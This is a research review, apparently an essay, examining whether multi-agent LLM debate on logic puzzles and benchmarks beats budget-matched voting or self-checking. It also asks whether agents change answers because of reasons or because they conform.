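The recovery rates also look too low to explain the team scores. At four players, the net gain was 63% of the puzzles that the team first got wrong. If two agents each recovered independently 34.4% of the time, as gemini-2.5-flash did, at least one would recover in only about 57% of cases, and a wrong solution often has more than one wrong role. Some opening failures were presumably three-way splits, which don't count as wrong majorities. Other corrections may have happened out of turn. For instance,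 an agent might have corrected Peter's role after the discussion of Rachel, and so already been right when Peter's round began. If so, the recovery rates mostly describe mistakes that agents had already missed several chances to correct, and agents corrected their mistakes more often over the whole debate than the rates suggest.

### A judge with the answer key

The study's most encouraging result is that agents were correct much more often when they followed well-argued opinions. Wu and colleagues had another model, deepseek-r1-0528, rate each agent's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the others on a scale from 1 to 4, for two of the mixed teams on puzzles with six and eight players. They counted an agent's behaviour as "rational" if it followed an opinion rated 3 or 4, whether its own or another agent's. Agents were correct more than 90% of the time after rational behaviour, but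 less than 55% of the time after irrational behaviour for every model except gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

Agents that follow highly rated opinions will usually end up right because those opinions usually support the right answer, so the result doesn't by itself show that following good arguments leads agents to the truth. Any judge that can solve the puzzle will tend to call arguments for the right answer sound, and Wu and colleagues put the correct solution in the judge's prompt. Their scoring guide also refers to the solution. A disagreement earns the top mark only if the agent correctly points out somebody's error, and an agent that disputes correct reasoning gets a 2.

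The scoring is only partly circular, because the guide also penalises laziness. An agent that agrees with a correct colleague gets a 2 if the only reason it gives is that they have the same answer. Some of the difference between 90% and 55% may well reflect better reasoning, but we can't tell from the study how much.

Hiding the solution from the judge would remove the most direct source of circularity but create another problem. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct may not be able to judge the reasoning behind it either. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o read complete debate logs without the answers and could overturn majority votes. It overturned them correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times. Even a capable judge may focus on the conclusion and overlook the argument, a known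 bias of model judges that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) calls "fallacy oversight".

These puzzles allow a solution to the problem, because a program can check whether each step of an argument follows from the statements and the hint. Ali and colleagues used a logic solver to do this when they trained models on the two-role version. With such a program, researchers could compare agents that were given a valid argument for the right answer with agents that were given an invalid argument for the same answer. If the first group corrected itself more often, the quality of the argument would be the likely cause.

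Wu and colleagues also report what they call a paradox in the ratings. On eight-player puzzles, teammates ended up correct 80% of the time when gpt-5-mini gave high-quality reasons, but 93% of the time when the weaker gpt-4.1-mini did. The researchers suggest that weak models can't recognise a good argument. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that gpt-4.1-mini had stronger teammates. Both models were talking to qwen-flash, but gpt-4.1-mini's other teammate was gemini-2.5-flash, the strongest member of its team, while gpt-5-mini's was gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

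### One task, and the models of 2025

Wu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied one kind of puzzle, which may not represent tasks with several valid answers, and their player-by-player format may not suit less structured problems. Their criteria for a good debate assume that the answer can be verified. They tried only a few teams and debate formats, and didn't look closely at how agents persuade each other, such as whether fallacies work.

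The researchers used inexpensive models, on a total budget of about $500, and add that stronger models may debate differently. The scores before and after debate are likely to become outdated first, since newer models would start with fewer mistakes. Recovery rates ranged from 3.6% to 34.4% even among the 2025 models, so they would need to be measured again for a team built from other models.

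## Do the gains come from argument or from extra attempts?

The puzzle study leaves this question open, because Wu and colleagues compared each team only with its own opening vote. They didn't give the same models an equal number of attempts without discussion or report how each team's best member did alone. Other researchers have compared debate with an equal number of separate attempts on other tasks. Most found that a vote among separate answers works about as well as a debate and uses less compute.

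### What the debate spent

In a debate about a puzzle with n players, each agent writes an opening solution, then for each player a discussion turn and a new solution, and finally a vote. That makes 2n + 2 outputs per agent. The opening vote uses only the three opening solutions.

| | Four players | Six players | Eight players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs per agent | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Outputs per team of three | 30 | 42 | 54 |
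| Team's gain over its opening vote (points) | 52.0 | 40.7 | 32.7 |
| Largest possible gain over its best member (points) | 34.0 | 19.6 | 13.3 |

A fair test of discussion needs a budget-matched control, a method that uses as many model outputs as the debate but lets no agents exchange messages. The usual choice is self-consistency, which draws several independent answers from one model and takes the most common. For a four-player puzzle, that would mean generating 30 separate solutions and taking the complete solution that appears most often.

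The published scores don't show how well this would work. The average agent solved about 35% of the four-player puzzles before the debate, and two different kinds of model could produce that figure. One solves the same 35% every time and never solves the rest, so it gains nothing from 30 tries. The other has a 35% chance on every puzzle and makes a different mistake whenever it fails. It would give the right solution about ten times in 30, far more often than any wrong one, so the vote would almost always be right.

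Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a general version of the second case. As the number of independent votes grows, the chance that the most common answer is right approaches certainty, provided the model is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer. This condition can hold even if the model gives the right answer well under half the time. If a wrong answer is the most likely, extra votes make it more likely to win.

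The other missing comparison is with the team's best member, the agent with the highest overall score. On four-player puzzles, the agents averaged 35.33% before the debate and the team scored 69.33% afterwards. The best member must have scored at least the average, so the team beat that member's pre-debate score by at most 34.0 points.

The real gain could be much smaller. At eight players, the agents averaged 22.66% at the start, and the team's final score was 36%. If the best agent had started at 36% and the other two at 16% each, the average would be about the same, but the team would have done no better than its best member. Such a spread is quite possible in the study's default team, which mixes strong and weak agents.

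### One agent that checks its answers

An agent that proposes a solution, checks it and tries again if it fails is probably a stronger baseline than a vote. Solving a Knight-Knave-Spy puzzle requires searching through many cases, but checking a proposed solution takes only one pass through the statements.

Suppose an agent working on the four-player example proposes that Rachel, Violet and Peter are knights and Olivia is the spy. Rachel's and Violet's statements are then true, as they should be. But there are no knaves, and zero is even, so both of Peter's claims are true. He said that exactly one of them is, so a knight has said something false and the agent has to try again. Since each puzzle has only one solution, any answer that passes the check is right.

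On the smallest puzzles, this method hardly needs a model. Checking the 32 possible assignments in random order would find the answer within 30 tries in 94% of puzzles, while the debating teams solved 69% with 30 outputs. If each check also counts as an output, 30 outputs allow only 15 tries, and random checking succeeds 47% of the time.

Larger puzzles are a better test because blind guessing rarely solves them. At eight players, 54 blind guesses would include the right one of 1,024 assignments only 5% of the time, far below the debate's 36%. A model's tries are better than blind guesses, though. If each had an independent 22.66% chance of being right, 18 tries (one agent's share of the debate) would include the right answer 99% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a model that fails a puzzle once will often fail it again. The model may also make mistakes in checking its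 answers, unless a program does the checking. Even so, repeated tries could fall well short of 99% and still match the debate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tried something similar on hard maths and exam questions. They gave a single agent ten times the usual output allowance so that it could verify its own work. It did about as well as a ten-agent debate or better, using a fraction of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With one model, Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 6 points higher on the exam questions. Unlike those tasks, the puzzles have a quick and certain check, so self-checking should if anything work better on them.

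### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change the agents' expected belief in the right answer. In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total, which is also the probability that the agent gives that answer. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching tally for every response it has seen, including its own.

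Suppose three identical agents each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Their belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. Each agent is therefore right with probability 0.6, and on average 1.8 of the three answers are right. The expected belief after one round is

(3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3) = 4.8 / 8 = 0.6

which is where the agents began. Any particular round can move them up or down:

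| Right answers in the round | Chance | New belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 0.750 | 84.4% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 0.625 | 68.4% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 0.500 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 0.375 | 31.6% |

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example. It goes up and down, but the expected amount after the next bet always equals the current amount.

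Voting does help in this model. At least two of the three opening answers are right 64.8% of the time (21.6% plus 43.2%), compared with 60% for any one agent. If the agents talk for one round and then vote, the vote is right 64.2% of the time, which is the average of the table's last column. Discussion makes the vote slightly less accurate because all three agents have updated on the same set of answers, and a vote works best when the voters' mistakes are independent.

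*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this kind of overlap weakens the vote. If the answers of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, N agents count as only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents in the paper's bound on the vote's error. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent agents.

The martingale theorem assumes symmetry, meaning that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears, including itself. This is true if the agents start out identical and all hear each other. It is also true if each agent hears only itself, so in this model an agent gains nothing on average by rethinking alone either. The condition can fail if the agents form a line or a ring and hear only their neighbours.

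It can also fail in a mixed team, such as Wu and colleagues' default team. When every agent hears all the others, the weaker agents tend to improve and the stronger ones to get worse. But the team's pooled belief stays level on average, provided all the agents hold their views equally firmly.

The agents' average accuracy more than doubled on the four-player puzzles. Agents that only counted each other's answers would be unlikely to improve that much, unless the ones that were right also held their views much more firmly. So the agents were probably doing more than counting. They may have learned from each other's reasoning or found their own mistakes when they looked at the puzzle again.

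### What can tip the balance

The agents in Choi and colleagues' model count answers but don't read the arguments for them. Liu and colleagues add a "private critique", in which each agent reads the debate and also adds to its tallies according to its own judgement of the answers. The critique helps if this judgement favours the right answer more than the agent's existing belief does.

Take the agents from the example, with a belief of 0.6, and let each critique add 2 to the tallies. If an agent's judgement is no better than its existing belief, 1.2 of that goes to the right answer and nothing changes on average. If its judgement is a little better, perhaps 1.5 goes to the right answer. The expected belief is then

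(3 + 1.8 + 1.5) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 6.3 / 10 = 0.63

The gain shrinks as the tallies grow. With the same advantage of 0.3, the second round would add 0.02 and the third 0.015. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then stall or get worse, while the agents' answers also become more alike. A critique that favours wrong answers lowers belief in the same way.

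Weighting answers by confidence can also break the symmetry. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have agents attach a confidence score to each answer and give more weight to confident answers. They prove that this raises the expected belief in the right answer if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. If right answers counted double in the example, the expected belief after one round would be about 0.66.

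Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence accurately and to use other agents' scores. Wu and colleagues didn't train their agents to do this, which may be why showing confidence scores made no clear difference in the puzzle debates.

A theorem in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which debate can beat the opening vote. At least one agent must start with a response that fits the truth better than it fits any alternative, and the others must update on that response roughly as ideal reasoners would. Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theorems don't conflict, because debate is neutral when the agents are interchangeable but can help when one of them brings something the others can recognise as better.

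The puzzle teams probably met the first of those conditions often, since one agent usually had the complete solution even when the opening vote was wrong. It is less certain whether the other agents could recognise that solution.

### Debate against voting on other tasks

Choi and colleagues tested their theory on seven sets of questions, with five copies of a model in each debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a vote among the five opening answers 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting scored higher than debate with both models, even though it used only a fraction of the outputs.

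The agents' average accuracy stayed mostly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts, but in some debates it rose or fell. Qwen agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds on a set of formal logic questions, while Llama agents rose from 63.4% to 69.8% after one exchange on arithmetic.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched the number of outputs exactly. They used 23 open models, most of them small. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, which took nine outputs. The control was a majority vote among nine separate answers from the same model. On four sets of questions with definite answers, the averages were:

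- single agent: 80.4%
- debate: 84.4%
- nine-answer vote: 84.8%

Debate therefore beat a single agent by 4 points, but nine attempts without discussion did the same. Debate and voting differed clearly only on common-sense questions, where voting scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%. Agents wrote about the same number of tokens under both methods, but in a debate they also have to read each other's messages, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

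Each of these teams consisted of copies of one model, but the puzzle study's default team combined different models. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also built 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote among nine separate answers from the same three models. The debates scored 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. The difference is small, but it was about the same in a repeat test with another sample of questions.

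Matching the number of outputs still doesn't show whether an agent learns from the other agents or just benefits from a second look. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this more directly. Ten copies of a model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasons before revising. In the "self-correction" control, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems. A vote decided the final answer in every condition.

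| Task | Model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard exam questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six cases and used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. The differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. In the other four cases, debate did significantly worse than the better of the two controls.

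On the hard maths, Qwen scored 25.6% with a single answer and 58.8% after the debate, but agents working alone, with the same revisions and a final vote, reached 61.0%. Comparing only the scores before and after the debate would have made discussion look responsible for the gain. The puzzle study reports gains of a similar size but has no such control.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents could read extracts of at most 140 tokens from each other's reasoning. A complete solution to a hard maths problem may be longer than that. Their results are therefore evidence against short, unguided exchanges between small identical models, but weaker evidence against a debate in which an agent can set out a whole proof.

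### Equal limits and hidden errors

Giving debate and voting equal resources is hard. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on two tasks and limited every method to 960 generated tokens per question. The methods were a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a two-agent debate with seven outputs, the last of which was a moderator's verdict.

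Debate came first in only one of the four combinations of model and task. On questions that require several facts from a text, Llama scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with a vote, while Ministral scored 47.0% with debate and 49.0% with a vote. On maths word problems, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with a vote, and Ministral did best with a single answer.

Although debate and voting shared a token limit, a debate on the text questions typically used 422 to 518 tokens, while a vote used 26 to 117. Debate's only win therefore took several times as many tokens. The limit also restricted some debate turns to 64 tokens, which leaves very little room to explain a mistake in a calculation. That may account for part of Llama's poor result in maths.

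Hu and colleagues also looked at which questions debate fixed. Compared with the three-answer vote on the text questions, Llama's debates fixed 47 answers and spoiled 37. The balance depended on how the vote had gone:

| Three separate answers | Fixed by debate | Spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 16 | 2 |

Debate was worthwhile only when all three answers were different. The puzzle debates also had better outcomes when the team started without a clear majority. But a vote among three different answers is little better than a random pick, so almost any second step should help in those cases.

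In Hu and colleagues' breakdown, 17 of the 47 questions that debate fixed (36%) had unanimous wrong votes. Their summary puts the share at 66%, but that figure also includes two-against-one votes. Debate therefore fixed some mistakes that checking the first answers for disagreement would have missed, but it also made about as many unanimous right answers wrong.

Scoring faults can also determine which method appears better. A debate's transcript grows every round, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Ferreira and colleagues found that some of their transcripts had reached this limit, leaving the agents no room to reply. The scoring program marked their empty answers as wrong. In one comparison, debate appeared to be 1.84 points worse than voting. After they reran the affected debates with more room, the difference was 0.06 points.

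The error can also favour debate. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate's apparent advantage on their hardest questions disappeared once they removed a limit on how much the control could write. Choi and colleagues found that debate beat voting on maths problems, 75.3% to 67.0%, with an older method of picking out the final answer from a model's text. When they told the agents to write their answers in a fixed format, voting led 94.0% to 88.7%.

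### Where debate has come out ahead

Debate does correct mistakes, but voting produced at least as many right answers from the same number of outputs. In Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after that exchange and stayed level through five rounds.

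In one of their set-ups, debate did beat a matched vote, by 2.8 points on exam questions. Each team had five agents made from four different models, with the weakest model used twice. This was the only significant win for debate among the mixed teams, so it could easily be chance.

Debate produces larger gains when models are trained for it. Liu and colleagues trained models on pairs of their own conflicting solutions, rewarding them for reaching the right answer after reading both. Five copies of their best model then scored 56.7% on maths problems by voting and 61.6% after one round of debate. Before this training, debate had slightly lowered the score of a comparable model.

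However, the debate used ten outputs and the vote only five. Liu and colleagues also report other votes by the same trained model, with 32 answers per problem on three of the four maths sets and four on the other. These votes averaged 65.0%, higher than the debate, but on those three sets they used about three times as many outputs, so this comparison is uneven too. A fair comparison would use a ten-answer vote. On the set where the vote used only four answers, it scored 88.4% and the debate 88.2%.

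Zhu and colleagues' trained agents also beat a vote on most tasks. On formal logic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% with a vote and 61.9% when its debates combined confidence scores with deliberately varied opening answers. The vote again used only the opening answers, whereas the debate ran for five rounds and started from five answers chosen from ten candidates. So the experiment shows that training can improve on ordinary debate, but not that debate beats a vote given the same amount of compute.

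Formal logic is the closest of these tasks to the puzzles, and ordinary debate did comparatively well on it. In Choi and colleagues' tests, two-round debates beat the vote with both models, but only by two questions out of 126 with one model and by one question with the other. By the fifth round, debate had fallen behind the vote with both models.

Yoa and colleagues suggest using debate selectively, with a leading agent that answers alone and consults another agent only if its own answer looks uncertain. They report that this performs as well as a full debate and uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. The approach is sensible if debate helps on only some questions and the leading agent can tell which of its answers are doubtful.

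For ordinary questions and small models without special training, extra attempts explain most or all of the improvement credited to debate. We can't yet conclude the same about Knight-Knave-Spy puzzles, because none of these experiments used them. A provable answer should make it easier for one agent to convince the others, but it also makes it easier for an agent to check its own work. Ferreira and colleagues list tasks with objectively verifiable answers among those they still need to test.

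The missing experiment would be cheap to run, like the original. The same agents would solve the same puzzles under three conditions, with the same number of outputs in each. In the first, they would debate as before. In the second, each agent would revise its own solution after every turn without seeing the others'. In the third, each would check its solution against the statements and try again if it failed. If the debating teams still did much better, the agents would almost certainly have learned something from each other.

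## Can the measures tell persuasion by reasons from conformity?

An agent that switches to the right answer after reading its teammates' messages may have been persuaded by an argument. It may also have conformed, copying the majority regardless of the reasons given, or changed its answer only because it was asked again. The debate record can look the same in all three cases. The difference matters most when the majority is wrong, because an agent that conforms will copy the mistake.

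### Four ways to ask again

Suppose an agent has called Peter a knight in the four-player puzzle, and both of its teammates have called him the spy. An experimenter can stop the debate there and continue it in four separate ways:

- ask the agent to answer again, without showing it anything from its teammates
- show it that both teammates say "spy", but not why
- show it their answers and their reasons
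- show it their answers, followed by neutral text as long as the reasons were

If the agent switches to "spy" when it is alone, it didn't need its teammates' influence. If it switches only after seeing their answers, the answers probably caused the switch. If it switches only after reading their reasons, and neutral text of the same length has no such effect, the content of the reasons is the likely cause. The neutral text controls for length, since a long message may sway a model more than a short one, whatever it contains.

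Models don't always give the same answer twice, so one switch proves little and the experimenter has to compare how often agents switch over many debates. Showing agents answers without reasons doesn't fully isolate conformity either, because an agent that sees "spy" may go back to the statements, try that role and find the proof itself.

### How many answers change without any peers?

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the first three versions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of those disputed questions, each copy answered again under every condition, starting each time from its own first answer. The table's first two columns of figures cover the disputed questions, and the last two cover all 4,900.

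| Condition | Answers changed | Agents right | Team vote right | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Asked again alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Saw peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Saw answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

When agents reconsidered alone, more than a third of their answers changed. Seeing peers' answers raised that share by about 10 percentage points, and seeing their reasons raised it by about 4 more. Agents became slightly more accurate at each step, but the reasons did not improve the team's vote. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading them corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

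Hao and colleagues then sorted the 5,200 cases by what it took to change the agent's answer. If the agent changed its answer when alone, they counted the case as instability. If it kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's after seeing only the peers' answers, they called it "strict conformity". In a third group, the agent kept its answer in both of those conditions and adopted a peer's only when it also saw the peers' reasons.

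| What it took | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasons | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Strict conformity cases make up 29.3% of the agents that kept their answers when alone, and slightly more of these changes corrected an answer than spoiled one. In the last row, reasons spoiled more answers than they corrected, but that row may make reasons look worse than they are because it contains only the stubborn cases. An agent that would have followed a sound argument is counted in the first row if it also changed its answer when alone.

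The 29.3% is probably too high as an estimate of conformity. An agent that kept its answer the first time it was alone might have changed it the second time. Its peers were copies of the same model, so they were quite likely to hold the answer it would have changed to. Asking every agent twice without peers would show how many of the 960 cases come from such changes.

How often answers change without peers also depends heavily on the set-up. When Hao and colleagues used a full set of science questions instead of only the disputed ones, 8.8% of answers changed after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% changed after a request to reconsider. On the exam questions, the rate ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. One model's rate therefore can't serve as the control for another, and none of these rates can replace the control that the puzzle study lacks.

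### Numbers and plausible mistakes

Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. Agents were right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. If agents followed only good reasons, one peer with a sound argument would be nearly as useful as two, so the jump between one and two suggests that the number of peers who hold an answer matters a great deal. This is discouraging for the puzzle teams, where often only one agent had the solution.

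Reasons have an effect of their own, though not always a good one. In another experiment, a single peer gave a wrong answer in one of four ways. The table shows how often agents adopted the answer in each case.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
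| General text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are not typical of debates. The general text was also about 130 tokens longer than the bare claim, and the wrong argument was about 100 tokens longer than the general text. Length alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the general text made DeepSeek less likely to adopt the answer. All three models were most easily misled by an argument about the question itself. An agent can therefore be persuaded by reasons and still be wrong, so a test has to check the reasons too.

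Telling agents to think independently doesn't solve the problem. Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the 20% of agents that seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and helpful switches by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change.

Some evidence also suggests that agents do more than average each other's views. Suppose three agents start 40%, 50% and 55% confident in the right diagnosis. If each only moves towards the others, none can go above 55%. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, repeatedly saw confidence in the right diagnosis climb past every agent's starting value. They explain this with a hidden "anchor", a belief of the agent's own that keeps pulling on its stated view. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding the anchor predicted the changes in unseen runs much better than averaging did (R-squared of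 0.44 against about 0.05). For gpt-oss-20b, it made the predictions worse. Every agent in these runs saw a neighbour's answer, so confidence might have climbed just as far if they hadn't seen one.

### Agreement in words and agreement in position

An agent can also sound agreeable or hostile without changing its position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models discuss 50 survey questions about politics and society. At each turn a member was told to be friendly and seek common ground, told to be hostile and test every position, or given no instruction about tone. Qian took five measurements:

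- how far the member said it agreed with the message it was answering
- how much agreement another model saw in the text of the reply
- how often the member changed its answer or position from turn to turn
- how the probabilities behind its answer and its support for its earlier reasoning moved
- how its final position compared with its first

Tone had a large effect on what members said. Depending on the committee, they reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5 to 19.3% under hostile ones. The text of the replies mostly matched these reports. But members changed their answer in only about 5% of turns, and their final choice was the same as their first in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons.

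Half of the answers changed in the comparable condition of Hao and colleagues' experiment. One reason for the gap is that they kept only the questions on which agents disagreed, while Qian's committees often had little to disagree about. Even without instructions about tone, their members reported strong agreement in 65 to 92% of replies. In one debate, both members rejected the claim that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. One challenged two of the other's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The other accepted both criticisms and rewrote its reasons, but had no cause to change its answer.

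Qian created more disagreement by privately instructing one member to oppose the other. The opposed members then reported mild disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%, but they changed their answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. Members who openly conceded changed their answer more often. In only 55 turns did a member meet with mild disagreement and then strongly agree with it. In those turns, the member changed its answer every time in the committees built from one developer's models and 55% of the time in the mixed ones.

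Qian's fourth measurement includes the control with neutral text. A model saw either its peer's message or filler, a bland procedural sentence repeated to about the same length, and then rated its own earlier statement from 1 to 7. In exchanges where both sides mildly disagreed, Qwen3.8-27B rated its statement 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the peer's message. A second model, Inkling, gave nearly the same rating in both cases (6.97 and 6.84). Length can't explain Qwen's lower rating, but the filler also removed the peer's disagreement, so Qwen may have been responding to the disagreement and not to the reasons for it. A fairer filler would keep the peer's verdict and replace only the argument.

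Opinion questions are useful for this kind of test because no member can win by knowing the answer. The results show that a transcript full of polite agreement or fierce argument is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind. But we can't use these questions to tell whether a change was a correction, whether a member that stood firm was sensible or stubborn, or how often agents would change their minds when faced with a proof. A member of Qian's committees could hear every argument and reasonably keep its view, but an agent that still assigns Peter the wrong role after reading a valid proof has made a mistake.

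### Giving in without losing the premise

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside models that had given in to a majority. They asked questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" To reach the correct answer, Madrid, a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After the model answered, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, for instance Rome, and the model answered again.

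At that moment the researchers read the model's internal state with a "Jacobian lens", which translates activity in the middle of a network into the words the model is poised to use. They recorded how often the original middle step (Spain) came among the top 100 words or word fragments, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated control. A score of 0 means Spain appeared in the top 100 as often as the control did.

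| Model | Gave in to three peers | Score for the original step | Score with the model's first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The scores cover only the models' answers after they had given in. When the models could see their first answers, all except Llama still clearly represented Spain while saying "Rome". When the researchers hid the first answers, all four models did. So a unanimous vote can overstate how much the agents share the reasoning behind it.

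This is weaker than showing that the agent secretly disagreed, and Ni and Zou say that they measured a premise, not a belief. The words "Sagrada Familia" may lead any model that knows the building to represent Spain, whatever it then answers. The models that adopted their peers' answer also represented the middle step behind that answer. In exploratory tests, artificially strengthening the middle step behind the first answer brought both Qwen models back to it, which suggests that the step still had some influence in those models. The same intervention failed with Gemma.

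Qwen3.5-4B also gave in 89% of the time when its first answer was hidden, up from 8% when it was visible. An agent may be much less likely to change its answer when it can see what it said before, so a comparison between debate and asking again has to show the agent the same earlier answer in both conditions.

### A polite exchange with bad reasons

Most measures of debate quality use only the transcript. An invented discussion of Peter's role illustrates what scores well on them. Agent A has the correct solution, in which Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and Peter is the spy. Agents B and C both answer that Peter is a knight and Olivia is the spy.

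B begins with "I agree with Agent C" and argues that Peter's statement is true, so he must be a knight. C writes "I support Agent B's careful analysis" and thanks A for a thoughtful point about spies. A thanks them both, writes "I agree with Agent B that Peter is being honest" and changes its answer for Peter to knight.

The agents are courteous, respond to one another, and end up unanimous. B argues that Peter is a knight because his statement is true, but spies can also tell the truth. The argument also contradicts B's own solution, which makes Peter's statement false, as the earlier check showed.

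A's new solution is also impossible. A changed only Peter's role, which left no spy, although the game manager said there was exactly one. An agent that had followed a reason would probably have reworked the other roles as well. Wu and colleagues had agents submit a full solution after every discussion, so a program could check each switch for such contradictions without access to the model's internals. Weak solvers also produce impossible solutions on their own, so the useful comparison is with agents that switch when they reconsider alone.

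### What the process measures count

Three recent papers offer process measures that could be applied to this exchange. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) developed measures for debates with no correct answer, then adapted them to multiple-choice questions. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) introduced TrueMAD, a form of debate in which each agent writes advice to each of the others. They used a model to rate the messages. Zargari Marandi (2026) used simple word counts to compare debates about inflation in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*.

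| Measure | What it counts | Agreement with people | Link to right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (Pitre and colleagues) | Changes of answer, weighted by a model's rating of the reasons given | 61–68% | correlation of 0.46–0.50 |
| Responsiveness (same) | Switches to an answer with more support among the other agents | 67–73% | 0.47–0.52 |
| Influence asymmetry (same) | How far one agent accounts for the others' switches (lower is better) | 65–76% | 0.50–0.55 |
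| Rebuttal precision (Bao and colleagues) | A model's rating, from 1 to 10, of whether a reply finds and explains a specific error | none reported | only through the accuracy of whole methods |
| Evidence independence (same) | A similar rating of whether a reply rests on reasoning or on what others think | none reported | only through the accuracy of whole methods |
| Peer-reference rate (Zargari Marandi) | Messages that name another agent and contain "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support" | none reported | none reported |
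| Argument diversity (same) | How few words the agents' messages have in common | none reported | none reported |

The invented exchange gets a perfect peer-reference rate because all three messages name another agent and contain "agree" or "support". A precise refutation that used none of the four words would score zero. Argument diversity is just as unreliable. "The number of knaves is odd" and "the number of knaves is even" share most of their words but lead to opposite conclusions about Peter, while the same bad argument put in different words counts as diverse.

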